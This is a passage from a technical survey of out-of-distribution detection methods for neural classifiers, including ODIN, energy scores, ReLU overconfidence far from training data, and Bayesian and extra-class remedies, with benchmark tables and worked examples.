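On CIFAR-10, ODIN lost most of its advantage without unfamiliar data to tune on, so the objection was serious. Generalized ODIN outperformed the tuned original in all four comparisons. But it requires training the classifier with a new structure, and the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.0% to 75.9%.

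Tuning remains a problem for newer detectors. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed that the choice of tuning set can change which detector performs best. They suggest training copies of the network with some classes left out and using those classes as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs.

### New styles and new classes

Hsu and colleagues also tested how well their method detects new styles and new subjects, using a classifier trained on photographs of 173 kinds of object. For sketches of the same objects, the AUROC was 75.5% with the MSP, 80.7% with untuned ODIN and 84.5% with Generalized ODIN. For photographs of new kinds of object, the MSP did best, at 75.1%, compared with 69.9% for ODIN and 69.8% for Generalized ODIN. Both ODIN methods were therefore better at detecting a change of style than a change of subject.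 *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) similarly found that ODIN clearly beat the MSP on one popular test collection but not on a set designed around new classes. It also found that the MSP was better at catching errors.

In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tuned detectors on separate classes that did not appear in the tests. They grouped unfamiliar images by how hard they were to tell from the familiar ones. The AUROCs were:

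| Score | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-10, easy | ImageNet, hard | ImageNet, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| MSP with mild temperature | 88.1% | 91.0% | 77.1% | 87.6% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.1% | 95.5% | 70.8% | 85.5% |

The mild temperature helped slightly everywhere. ODIN beat the MSP only on the easy ImageNet group, and Generalized ODIN's large gains on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to ImageNet. Input perturbation may add nothing at that scale. *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) ran ODIN on ImageNet with T at 1,000 and ε at zero because perturbation did not improve the results. That version of ODIN amounts to the top logit minus the mean logit.

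### A judge with only two options

Temperature can reorder inputs only when there are at least three classes. With two, let d be the gap between the logits. The formula for the MSP becomes

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

At any temperature, a larger gap gives a higher score, so inputs are always ranked by their gaps, as *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) also proves. Temperature therefore cannot change the AUROC or FPR95. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that the same holds with any number of classes if the score is the margin between the top two logits.

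For a judge that accepts or rejects proposals, such as the hospital's policy classifier, temperature only moves the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the judge's decision stands without human review when the gap d is above 1.39 × T. At a temperature of 3.5, the gap must be above 4.85, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.992 without temperature scaling. If the contested transplant proposal has a gap of 6 and a routine proposal has a gap of 5, any combination of temperature and threshold that sends the transplant proposal to a person also sends the routine one.

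ODIN's input perturbation can still reorder inputs in the two-class case, because it widens the gap between the two logits more for some inputs than for others. The direction that widens the gap is the same at every T, so temperature doesn't affect the perturbation, and only its size, ε, is left to tune. Generalized ODIN can also change the order, because its divisor varies between inputs.

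## What does the energy score measure that softmax discards?

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that also depends on the logits' overall height. They argued that this height shows how familiar an input is, and that their score follows the probability density of the inputs, or roughly how common such inputs are. The score detected unfamiliar images better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in most of their tests. The case for a link to density is much weaker, because ordinary training does not fix the height of the logits.

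### The softmax denominator

When the softmax divides by the sum of the exponentiated logits, it discards the size of that sum, which was 23.80 for the cat photograph with logits of 3, 1 and 0. The energy score is minus the natural logarithm of the sum:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(fᵢ(x)),

where fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i. The photograph's energy is therefore −ln 23.80, or −3.17. High logits give low energy, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign of a familiar input. Their detector rejects an input if its energy is above a threshold, which they set so that most familiar inputs pass.

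Since the MSP is the exponentiated top logit divided by the same sum, taking logarithms gives

ln MSP = energy + top logit.

For the photograph, −3.17 + 3 = −0.17, which is the logarithm of 0.844. Rearranging the formula shows what energy consists of:

energy = −(top logit) + ln MSP.

Energy equals minus the top logit plus the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The second term is small, because with N classes the MSP is at least 1/N, so its logarithm lies between −ln N and 0. With ten classes, energy is at most 2.3 below minus the top logit. The second term also makes abstention less likely when there is a close runner-up, because the runner-up lowers the MSP, which lowers the energy and makes the input look more familiar.

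Four pairs of logits from a two-class classifier show the difference:

| Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 99.995% | −10.00 |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | −10.69 |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | −1.69 |
| 1 and −9 | 99.995% | −1.00 |

The MSP depends only on the gap between the logits, while energy depends mostly on their height. A trigger that requires an MSP of at least 80% would send the two evenly split cases to a person. A trigger that requires an energy below −5 would send the two cases with low logits. It would let the 10 and 10 case through, and that case would score as slightly more familiar than the one-sided case of 10 and 0.

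### Tests on photographs

Liu and colleagues used the identity to explain why the MSP might detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The energies are further apart, but both scores rank this pair correctly, and only the ranking affects AUROC. It takes many images to establish whether energy ranks inputs better overall.

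These are the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the MSP first and energy second:

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes (iSUN) | 56.0% → 33.7% | 89.8% → 92.6% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 59.5% → 40.1% | 88.2% → 89.9% |
| Scenes (LSUN), cropped | 30.8% → 8.3% | 95.7% → 98.4% |
| Scenes (LSUN), resized | 52.2% → 27.6% | 91.4% → 94.2% |
| Textures | 59.3% → 52.8% | 88.5% → 85.2% |
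| House numbers (SVHN) | 48.5% → 35.6% | 91.9% → 91.0% |
| Average | 51.0% → 33.0% | 90.9% → 91.9% |

The average FPR95 fell by 18 percentage points, but the average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers. The two measures can move differently because FPR95 is measured at one lenient threshold, whereas AUROC covers all thresholds. On textures, energy did better at the lenient threshold, but AUROC dropped enough that energy must have done worse at some stricter ones. An operator who wants to let through only the clearest cases could therefore be worse off with energy.

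The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where the average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, so the detector still accepted nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar images. With a classifier trained on house numbers, FPR95 fell from 22.5% to 13.8%.

Energy roughly matched ODIN, which averaged an FPR95 of 35.7% on the CIFAR-10 test, without ODIN's input perturbation or tuning. It also did best without a high temperature. Liu and colleagues tried dividing the logits by temperatures of up to 1,000 (and multiplying the resulting energy by the same number), and FPR95 rose. At a very large temperature T,

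energy ≈ −T ln N − mean logit,

so the ranking depends only on the mean logit and ignores how far the top one stands out.

### Training a gap into the energy

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers to give familiar images low energy and other images high energy. This requires a collection of outliers, for which they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge set of pictures from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. To the usual cross-entropy loss they added 0.1 times the sum of two penalties:

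- for familiar images, the average of max(0, E − m_in)²
- for outliers, the average of max(0, m_out − E)²

Familiar images incur a penalty only if their energy is above the margin m_in, and outliers only if theirs is below m_out.

The appendix gives the best m_in as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and the best m_out as −5 for both. The main text seems to have the margins swapped, since its list of candidates for m_in starts at −3. Only the appendix values make sense. With the CIFAR-10 values, a familiar image with an energy of −11.19 incurs a penalty of 11.81², or 139, and an outlier at −7.11 incurs 2.11², or 4.5. With the margins swapped, neither image would incur a penalty, so training would not push their energies apart.

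Outlier Exposure is an earlier method that uses the same outliers but trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. The averages over the same six sets of unfamiliar images were as follows.

| Method | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 91.9% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
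| Outlier Exposure | 8.5% | 98.3% | 58.1% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuned energy | 3.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor and barely changed classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 85.8% to 29.0% for house numbers but only from 81.0% to 67.2% for iSUN scenes. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run.

The fine-tuned score has a clearer meaning than the original. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that, in the ideal case, it ranks inputs exactly as a classifier trained to separate familiar images from the outliers would. If p is the probability that an image came from the familiar set, the best possible energy with margins of −23 and −5 is −(5 + 18p). An image that is equally likely to have come from either set gets −14.

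The score therefore depends on the choice of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with a different collection, OpenImages. Fine-tuned energy had an average FPR95 of 18.6% over seven test sets, compared with 53.0% for the MSP of an ordinary classifier. But with CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar inputs, it did worse than the plain MSP, with an FPR95 of 65.6% against 60.4% and an AUROC of 76.9% against 89.6%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell by about one point. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that CIFAR's creators drew its images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which helps explain why outliers from that collection work better.

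Engineers may have no suitable outliers to train on, especially in medicine or industry. In *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) instead apply simple transformations, such as rotation, to the familiar images, then fine-tune the network to give the altered copies higher energy than the originals.

### Does energy follow density?

The argument for density starts with a formula that turns any energy into a probability density:

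p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the total probability equal 1. Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by low energy is the same as ranking them by high p(x). Liu and colleagues concluded that energy is provably aligned with the density of the inputs, and *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats the claim.

The algebra is correct, but p(x) is the density that the formula constructs from the network's own logits. An untrained network with random weights would define a density in the same way, so any resemblance between p(x) and the distribution of real inputs would have to come from training.

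Cross-entropy training does not require any such resemblance. Adding any input-dependent quantity c(x) to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(c(x)), which cancels. The probabilities and the loss stay the same on every example, but the energy falls by c(x). In the table of four pairs, subtracting 9 from both logits turns 10 and 0 into 1 and −9, and 10 and 10 into 1 and 1.

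The shift can remove all the information from the energy score. Replacing the cat photograph's logits with the logarithms of its probabilities gives −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. These produce the same probabilities, but their exponentials sum to 1, so the energy is 0. A classifier that did this for every input would make the same predictions with the same loss, but its energy score would always be 0 and therefore useless for deciding when to abstain.

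Researchers have noted in several contexts that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) proposed reading a classifier's logits as a density. They acknowledged that this used a degree of freedom that ordinary classifiers ignore, and they added a second training objective to give it a meaning. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) used the shift to argue that individual logits are meaningless on their own. They were studying heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier.

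*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a widely used image classifier. Changing the network without altering its softmax outputs badly distorted heatmaps computed from the logits but left those computed from the probabilities unchanged. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) made a related criticism of the energy score itself, giving an explicit example in which energy does not follow likelihood.

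Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, points out that an energy threshold tests exactly the quantity that changes when the same constant is added to every logit. If such a trigger works, it relies on regularities that training happens to produce but the loss does not enforce.

### Would density be a good score anyway?

Even a score that followed density might not detect unfamiliar inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates familiar images from random noise. Such a classifier may still be poor at separating one kind of photograph from another. In their tests, PixelCNN++, a model trained to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 photographs, had an AUROC of 7% against house numbers, meaning it nearly always rated the house numbers as more probable than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

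Grathwohl and colleagues' own results also count against the density explanation. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier so that its energy would fit the distribution of the images. The density score had an AUROC of 67% for detecting images of house numbers, while the same network's MSP reached 89%. Liu and colleagues reported 91% for the energy of a network trained only to classify.

The density score and the energy score are the same quantity up to a constant. A reviewer on NeurIPS's page for *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) asked why the energy score worked so much better without density training. The reply satisfied the reviewer, but the page does not include it. The networks trained with and without a density objective differed in other ways, and training an energy to fit a density is difficult and unstable. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether density explains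 the energy score's success, but it gives little reason to think so. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, likewise found that energy-based models trained to fit a density were not inherently better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than other density estimators.

### Why energy can still work

One reply to the shift objection is that training may align the logits with density by accident. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that this happens in ordinary networks. When they trained networks to strengthen the alignment, the gradients explained predictions better, and when they weakened it, the gradients explained them worse. This support is indirect because they tested explanations, not the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

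How the network is trained suggests a simpler reason. When it trains on the cat photograph with the label "cat", the loss pushes the cat logit up with a strength of 0.156, and the dog and fox logits down with strengths of 0.114 and 0.042. These pushes always sum to zero, so if the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features, ordinary gradient descent leaves the total of the weights across classes unchanged. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then pulls that total towards zero, so the mean logit ends up close to zero on every input, familiar or not.

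So the loss permits any shift, but this common way of training mostly prevents one. A high top logit then means that one class scores well above the average, which is also what ODIN measures at a large temperature. This may be why the two methods performed similarly in Liu and colleagues' tests. It would also explain why the energy score did worse at a high temperature, where it ranks inputs by their mean logit, which carries almost no information in such a network.

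A two-class judge trained like this, such as the hospital's policy classifier, would gain nothing by switching from MSP to energy. If its logits average zero, they must be opposites, such as 5 and −5. Logits of 10 and 10 cannot occur, and a larger gap always means both a higher MSP and a lower energy, so the two scores rank every input in the same order. Some other training methods, such as the optimizer Adam, rescale the update to each weight separately, so the updates no longer cancel exactly and the average logit can vary more freely.

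### A judge with one logit

Many yes-or-no classifiers produce a single logit, z, and compute the probability of "yes" as 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the same as a softmax in which the "no" logit is always 0, so minus the energy is ln(1 + exp(z)):

| Logit | Probability of "yes" | MSP | Minus the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.995% | 10.00 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

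The score is high for a confident "yes" and almost zero for a confident "no". If the hospital's classifier used one logit for "acceptable", an energy trigger would treat the most clearly unacceptable proposals as the least familiar and send them to a person before any evenly split proposal. If the logit were for "unacceptable", the trigger would send the most clearly acceptable proposals first. If the same classifier were written with two logits, z/2 and −z/2, minus the energy would be 5.00 for both confident answers and 0.69 for the even split.

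This asymmetry is useful if zero means "nothing here fits". Marín's ZeroPoint, a small model that matches a request to one option from a list, has an extra "empty answer" whose energy is always zero. Because that energy is fixed, the model can't shift every energy by the same amount. It picks an option only if that option's energy is far enough below zero. When none of the three options suited a request about an alarm, a softmax over them gave each about 33%, as it would if all three were equally good, while ZeroPoint gave almost all the probability to the empty answer.

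On 450 requests with no correct option, ZeroPoint still picked one 31.8% of the time, compared with 39.3% to 54.9% for three other models built for such decisions. When there was a correct option, ZeroPoint ranked it first only 43.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% to 58.4% for the others. Marín's comparisons with the same encoder and data suggest that the fixed zero helps only a little. Most of the benefit came from training on examples with no correct option, and ordinary classifier training has no such examples.

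### Variants of the energy score

The simplest variant uses the top logit alone. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) notes the standard bound that minus the energy lies between the top logit and the top logit plus ln N. The two scores therefore usually rank inputs similarly. A version that sums only the k largest exponentials falls in between. For the cat photograph, it gives 3.00 with one logit, 3.13 with two and 3.17 with all three. Ignoring the lowest logits matters more when there are thousands of classes, because many small terms can add up.

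Another approach, activation shaping, changes internal features before the network computes the logits. Suppose one feature has a value of 20 and contributes to two logits with weights of 0.3 and 0.2. It adds 6 and 4 to them, which could make a strange image look familiar. Capping the feature at 5 reduces those contributions to 1.5 and 1. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* similarly pulls extreme features back into a typical range, then scores the input mainly with energy.

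*TriScore* (2026) corrects for a different problem: some classes get higher logits on average across familiar images, regardless of the evidence in a particular image. It subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, then combines the result with two other signals. The subtraction removes a constant offset for each class, but not a shift that varies between inputs.

None of these corrections can recover information that the logits lack. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) points out that a familiar and an unfamiliar input can have different internal features but identical energy. This happens when the last layer discards the difference, so both inputs produce the same logits.

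Including the overall level of the logits seems to make a score worse at catching ordinary mistakes. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the MSP did best, followed by the top logit and then energy. The formulas suggest that this order comes from how each score treats a close runner-up, which makes a mistake more likely. A close runner-up lowers the MSP, leaves the top logit unchanged and makes the energy score indicate slightly more confidence.

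## Why do ReLU networks grow more confident far from their training data?

Most of the tests so far compared one collection of ordinary images with another. A harsher test is to move an input further and further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a very common kind of network, the classifier's confidence then almost always rises towards 100%. Ideally, it would fall towards an even split between the classes.

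A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The proof covers networks that combine ReLUs with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling. Many standard image classifiers fit this description.

### Why a straight path ends in a single region

For any input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only computes weighted sums of weighted sums, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network with 100 ReLUs has at most 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, so these patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

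If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, αx moves outwards from the origin along a ray. Because the regions are convex, the ray can never return to a region it has left. There are only finitely many regions, so it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate.

Hein and colleagues' main theorem follows from this. In region l, the logits are Vˡx + aˡ, where the matrix Vˡ has one row per class. If no region's matrix has two identical rows, then for almost any input x, the network's probability for some class at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

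Let vₖ be the row for class k in the final region, so the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. As α grows, the class with the largest vₖ · x eventually has the largest logit, and its gap Δᵢ over each other class i grows linearly with α. The MSP is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δᵢ)), where the sum is over the other classes. Each exponential shrinks to zero, so the MSP approaches 1.

The exceptions to "almost any" are the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit. The condition on the rows rules out regions where two classes would tie in every direction. Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition, and if a region did break it, the exception would apply only to inputs in that region.

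### An example with one input

Suppose a network has a single input x and two classes, A and B. When x is positive, the logits are 2x for A and −x for B. When x is negative, they are x for A and 3x for B. Two ReLUs are enough to build this network. Class A has the higher logit in both cases, by 3x when x is positive and by 2|x| when x is negative.

| x | Logits | MSP | MSP at T = 1,000 | Energy |
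|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 and −1,000 | 100% | 95.3% | −2,000 |
| 5 | 10 and −5 | 99.99997% | 50.4% | −10.0 |
| 1 | 2 and −1 | 95.3% | 50.1% | −2.0 |
| −1 | −1 and −3 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 0.9 |
| −5 | −5 and −15 | 99.995% | 50.2% | 5.0 |
| −1,000 | −1,000 and −3,000 | 100% | 88.1% | 1,000 |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) tends to 100% in both directions. A temperature of 1,000 only stretches the scale, so the network is now as confident at a distance of 1,000 as it was at a distance of 1. However high the temperature, the gap between the logits eventually grows large enough to produce high confidence. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN's input perturbation cannot help, since it pushes each input towards higher confidence. A reject option doesn't help either if it relies on the same probabilities.

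Energy falls without limit as x increases, making the input look more and more familiar, and rises without limit as x decreases. A trigger that accepts energies below −5 would accept every x above about 2.5 and reject every negative x, including the distant ones that the MSP accepts with near certainty.

Far along a ray, energy is roughly minus the top logit, so it fails only where at least one logit keeps growing, and it flags the input where all logits fall. Inputs where all logits fall may be rare in practice because a common way of training keeps the mean logit close to zero, as the discussion of the energy score explained. If the mean is exactly zero everywhere, the logits' slopes along a ray sum to zero. Unless the slopes are all zero, at least one is positive, and the energy falls. In such a network, energy would fail along almost every ray, just as the MSP does.

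### How far is far?

The theorem describes what happens as inputs are scaled towards infinity, so it doesn't show how far out the overconfidence begins. Hein and colleagues measured this by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor α until the network was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, a factor of 8.1 or less was enough in half of the trials. The corresponding figure was 9.9 for CIFAR-100, 28.1 for house numbers and only 1.5 for handwritten digits.

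The resulting inputs are not valid images, because most of their pixel values exceed the maximum brightness. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not guarantee high confidence on valid images. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the excessive values to the valid range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images. Scaling can therefore find valid images that wrongly receive high confidence.

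Other kinds of data have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to forecasts of a patient's condition, with time as an input. It reports that predictions reach their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the time points given to the model. A classifier that screens policies could face a similar problem if its inputs included a budget or the number of people affected, since a system searching for good policies may propose figures well outside the range in the classifier's training data.

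### A classifier that does lose confidence

The failure is a property of the architecture, and some other classifiers, such as radial basis function (RBF) networks, do not have it. Each logit in an RBF network is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. A bump's height at distance r from its centre is exp(−γr²), where a larger γ makes the bump narrower. Far from every training example, all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the softmax gives each class about the same probability.

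Hein and colleagues' second theorem specifies how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

where A measures how much the bump weights differ between classes. (To compute A, add up the absolute differences between two classes' weights, and take the largest total over all pairs of classes.) With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the distance comes to about 2.5. Beyond that, the confidence of this network cannot exceed 51%.

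However, people do not use RBF networks to classify photographs, and Hein and colleagues described finding a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Training on noise

In the meantime they proposed a change in training, which they call confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Half of each training batch consists of noise images, which they made by generating random pixels or shuffling the pixels of real images, then blurring the result. The network is trained on the real images with the usual cross-entropy loss. On the noise images, the penalty is the logarithm of the network's top probability. This penalty is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability.

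A network might learn to be unsure about these noise images and still be confident about slightly different ones. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore searches around each noise image for the version that makes the network most confident, and applies the penalty to that version. The search can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the mean MSP of networks trained on CIFAR-10. A network that split its probability evenly between the ten classes would have an MSP of 10%.

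| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The classifier's error rate was 8.4% with ACET and 8.9% with ordinary training, so ACET did not reduce accuracy. On house numbers, ACET lowered the FPR95 from 78.3% to 11.8%. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 much more than noise does, the FPR95 fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%. Training on noise helped the network detect noise and some images that are very unlike its training set.

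The theorem still applies because the network is still a ReLU network. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on handwritten digits, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. ACET did better when pixel values were clipped to the valid range. The share of scaled noise images with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on CIFAR-100, but only to 50.2% on house numbers.

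### Averaging over possible weights

A guarantee requires changing how the network turns its features into probabilities. One way is to stop treating the trained weights as certain. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and averages their predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that doing this for the last layer is enough. They used a Laplace approximation, which puts a bell curve around the trained weights that is wider where the training data constrain them less. An engineer can add it to a trained network.

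With two classes, let m be the average gap between the logits and v the variance of that gap. The confidence is then approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)), where

z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v).

Far from the data, m and the square root of v both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant and the confidence levels off below 100%.

For example, suppose the gap grows by 3 for each unit of distance, with a standard deviation of 2 per unit. The confidence is 86.7% at a distance of 1 and levels off at about 91.6% by a distance of 10. That is better than 100% but would still pass a threshold of 0.8. With a standard deviation of 6 per unit, the confidence would level off at 69%. The theorem guarantees a ceiling, but the uncertainty about the weights determines whether it is low enough to be useful.

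Kristiadi and colleagues tested this with noise images scaled up by a factor of 100. On a two-class problem from CIFAR-10, the ordinary network gave them a mean confidence of 98.9%, and its AUROC for detecting them was 11.3%. Temperature scaling did not change the AUROC. The Bayesian last layer lowered the mean confidence to 50.6% and raised the AUROC to 99.5%. It also lowered the mean confidence on familiar photographs, from 96.3% to 76.4%, so an operator would need to reset any existing threshold.

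The proof covers only two classes. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes and noise scaled by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer again worked almost perfectly. It failed with all ten handwritten digits, where its mean confidence on the scaled noise was 99.9% and its AUROC was 9.6%. A version that treated every layer as uncertain needed more computation but reached an AUROC of 97.3%. The gains on real unfamiliar images were small. For example, the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on house numbers rose from 95.8% to 96.4%.

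*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, removes the ceiling problem. With a finite number of ReLUs, the variance can grow only with the square of the distance. The researchers added a random term that behaves like infinitely many more ReLUs spread over the whole input space, and the variance of this term grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator of z then outgrows the numerator, so z goes to zero and the confidence falls to an even split. The extra term is negligible near the training data and does not change the average logits, so accuracy hardly suffers.

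### Adding a class that wins far away

Another approach keeps ordinary, fixed weights and adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. A plain "none of these" class offers no guarantee, because its logit is linear, like the others, and may be smaller than they are. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) instead computes the extra logit from the squares of the network's final features, with weights that must be positive, so that it eventually outgrows the linear logits.

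In the one-input example, suppose the extra class has a logit of 0.1x² − 5. At x = 5 this is −2.5, far below class A's logit of 10. From about x = 22 the extra class has the highest logit, and at x = 100 its logit is 995 while class A's is 200. In the negative direction, class A's logit falls, and the extra class has the highest logit sooner, from about x = −3.7.

Rashid and colleagues' method, PreLoad, adds an extra class and trains it on 300,000 varied images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. They proved that none of the original classes can reach 100% confidence in the limit. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class eventually has the highest probability along almost every ray, under a condition like Hein and colleagues'.

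The table shows FPR95 for networks trained from scratch. The far-away inputs are noise images scaled by 10,000. The "realistic" columns average over six sets of unfamiliar images, including other photographs and ordinary noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, far away | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 77.2% |
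| Outlier Exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Plain "none" class | 20% | 5.7% | 20% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 25.9% |

PreLoad had an FPR95 of 0% on far-away inputs for all five training sets. A network fine-tuned with Liu and colleagues' energy loss had an FPR95 of 100% for four of the five and 38.4% for the other, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). So training with outliers does not by itself prevent the failure the theorem describes.

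The guarantee adds little on realistic images, though, where the plain "none" class did about as well as PreLoad. This suggests that most of the benefit there came from having an extra class and outliers to train it on. A detector that fitted bell curves to the network's final features caught every far-away input, but its FPR95 on the realistic CIFAR-10 test was 38.0%. An engineer therefore has to test far-away inputs and realistic ones separately.

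### Other measures of uncertainty

The problem may be relying on a single network's top probability. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits: Uncertainty Estimation with ReLU Classifiers Fails at Reliable OOD Detection*, examined several alternatives, including some that combine many networks. They focused on medical records, where one measurement can be extreme while the rest look normal, so they studied what happens when one feature grows without limit.

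Their theorem covers four measures:

- the largest softmax probability
- class variance, which is how much the networks' probabilities for each class differ, averaged over the classes
- predictive entropy, which is how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread
- mutual information, which subtracts the networks' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction, and is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty

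It applies to ensembles of separately trained networks and to Monte Carlo dropout, provided that every logit depends on the growing feature in each network's final region. All four measures then settle at fixed values, so moving the input ten times further away no longer makes it look more unusual.

An ensemble's averaged probability can level off far from the training data without being confident. Suppose five networks judge a proposal with an enormous budget, and each is almost certain of its own verdict. If all five choose "acceptable", the averaged probability is about 100% and the class variance is about zero. If three choose "acceptable" and two "unacceptable", the average stays near 60% however large the budget becomes, and a threshold of 80% would send the proposal to a person. Whether the ensemble catches the input depends on whether its members happen to disagree as the budget grows.

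Ulmer and Cinà accept that detection can succeed when the networks are diverse, but point to other studies in which it often fails. In their own experiments, which used only a toy dataset with two features, an ensemble trained to encourage diversity had smaller areas of fixed uncertainty than an ordinary one. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on an ensemble far from the data, but it does not show that ensembles are useless there.

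### Networks that the theorem does not cover

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, and one type, layer normalisation, limits this growth in confidence. It takes the activations for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their spread. If an input becomes a thousand times larger, so does the spread, and the division cancels most of the growth. Rashid and colleagues note that the logits then stay bounded, so the confidence cannot approach 100% in the way that Hein and colleagues describe. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because after training it divides by a spread measured on the training data, which does not grow with the new input.

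Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a network keeps the trained network's average output bounded, however far the input is from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The proof assumes infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained with squared error, whereas classifiers normally have finite width and use cross-entropy. In small experiments, finite networks without layer normalisation continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data, while those with it quickly levelled off.

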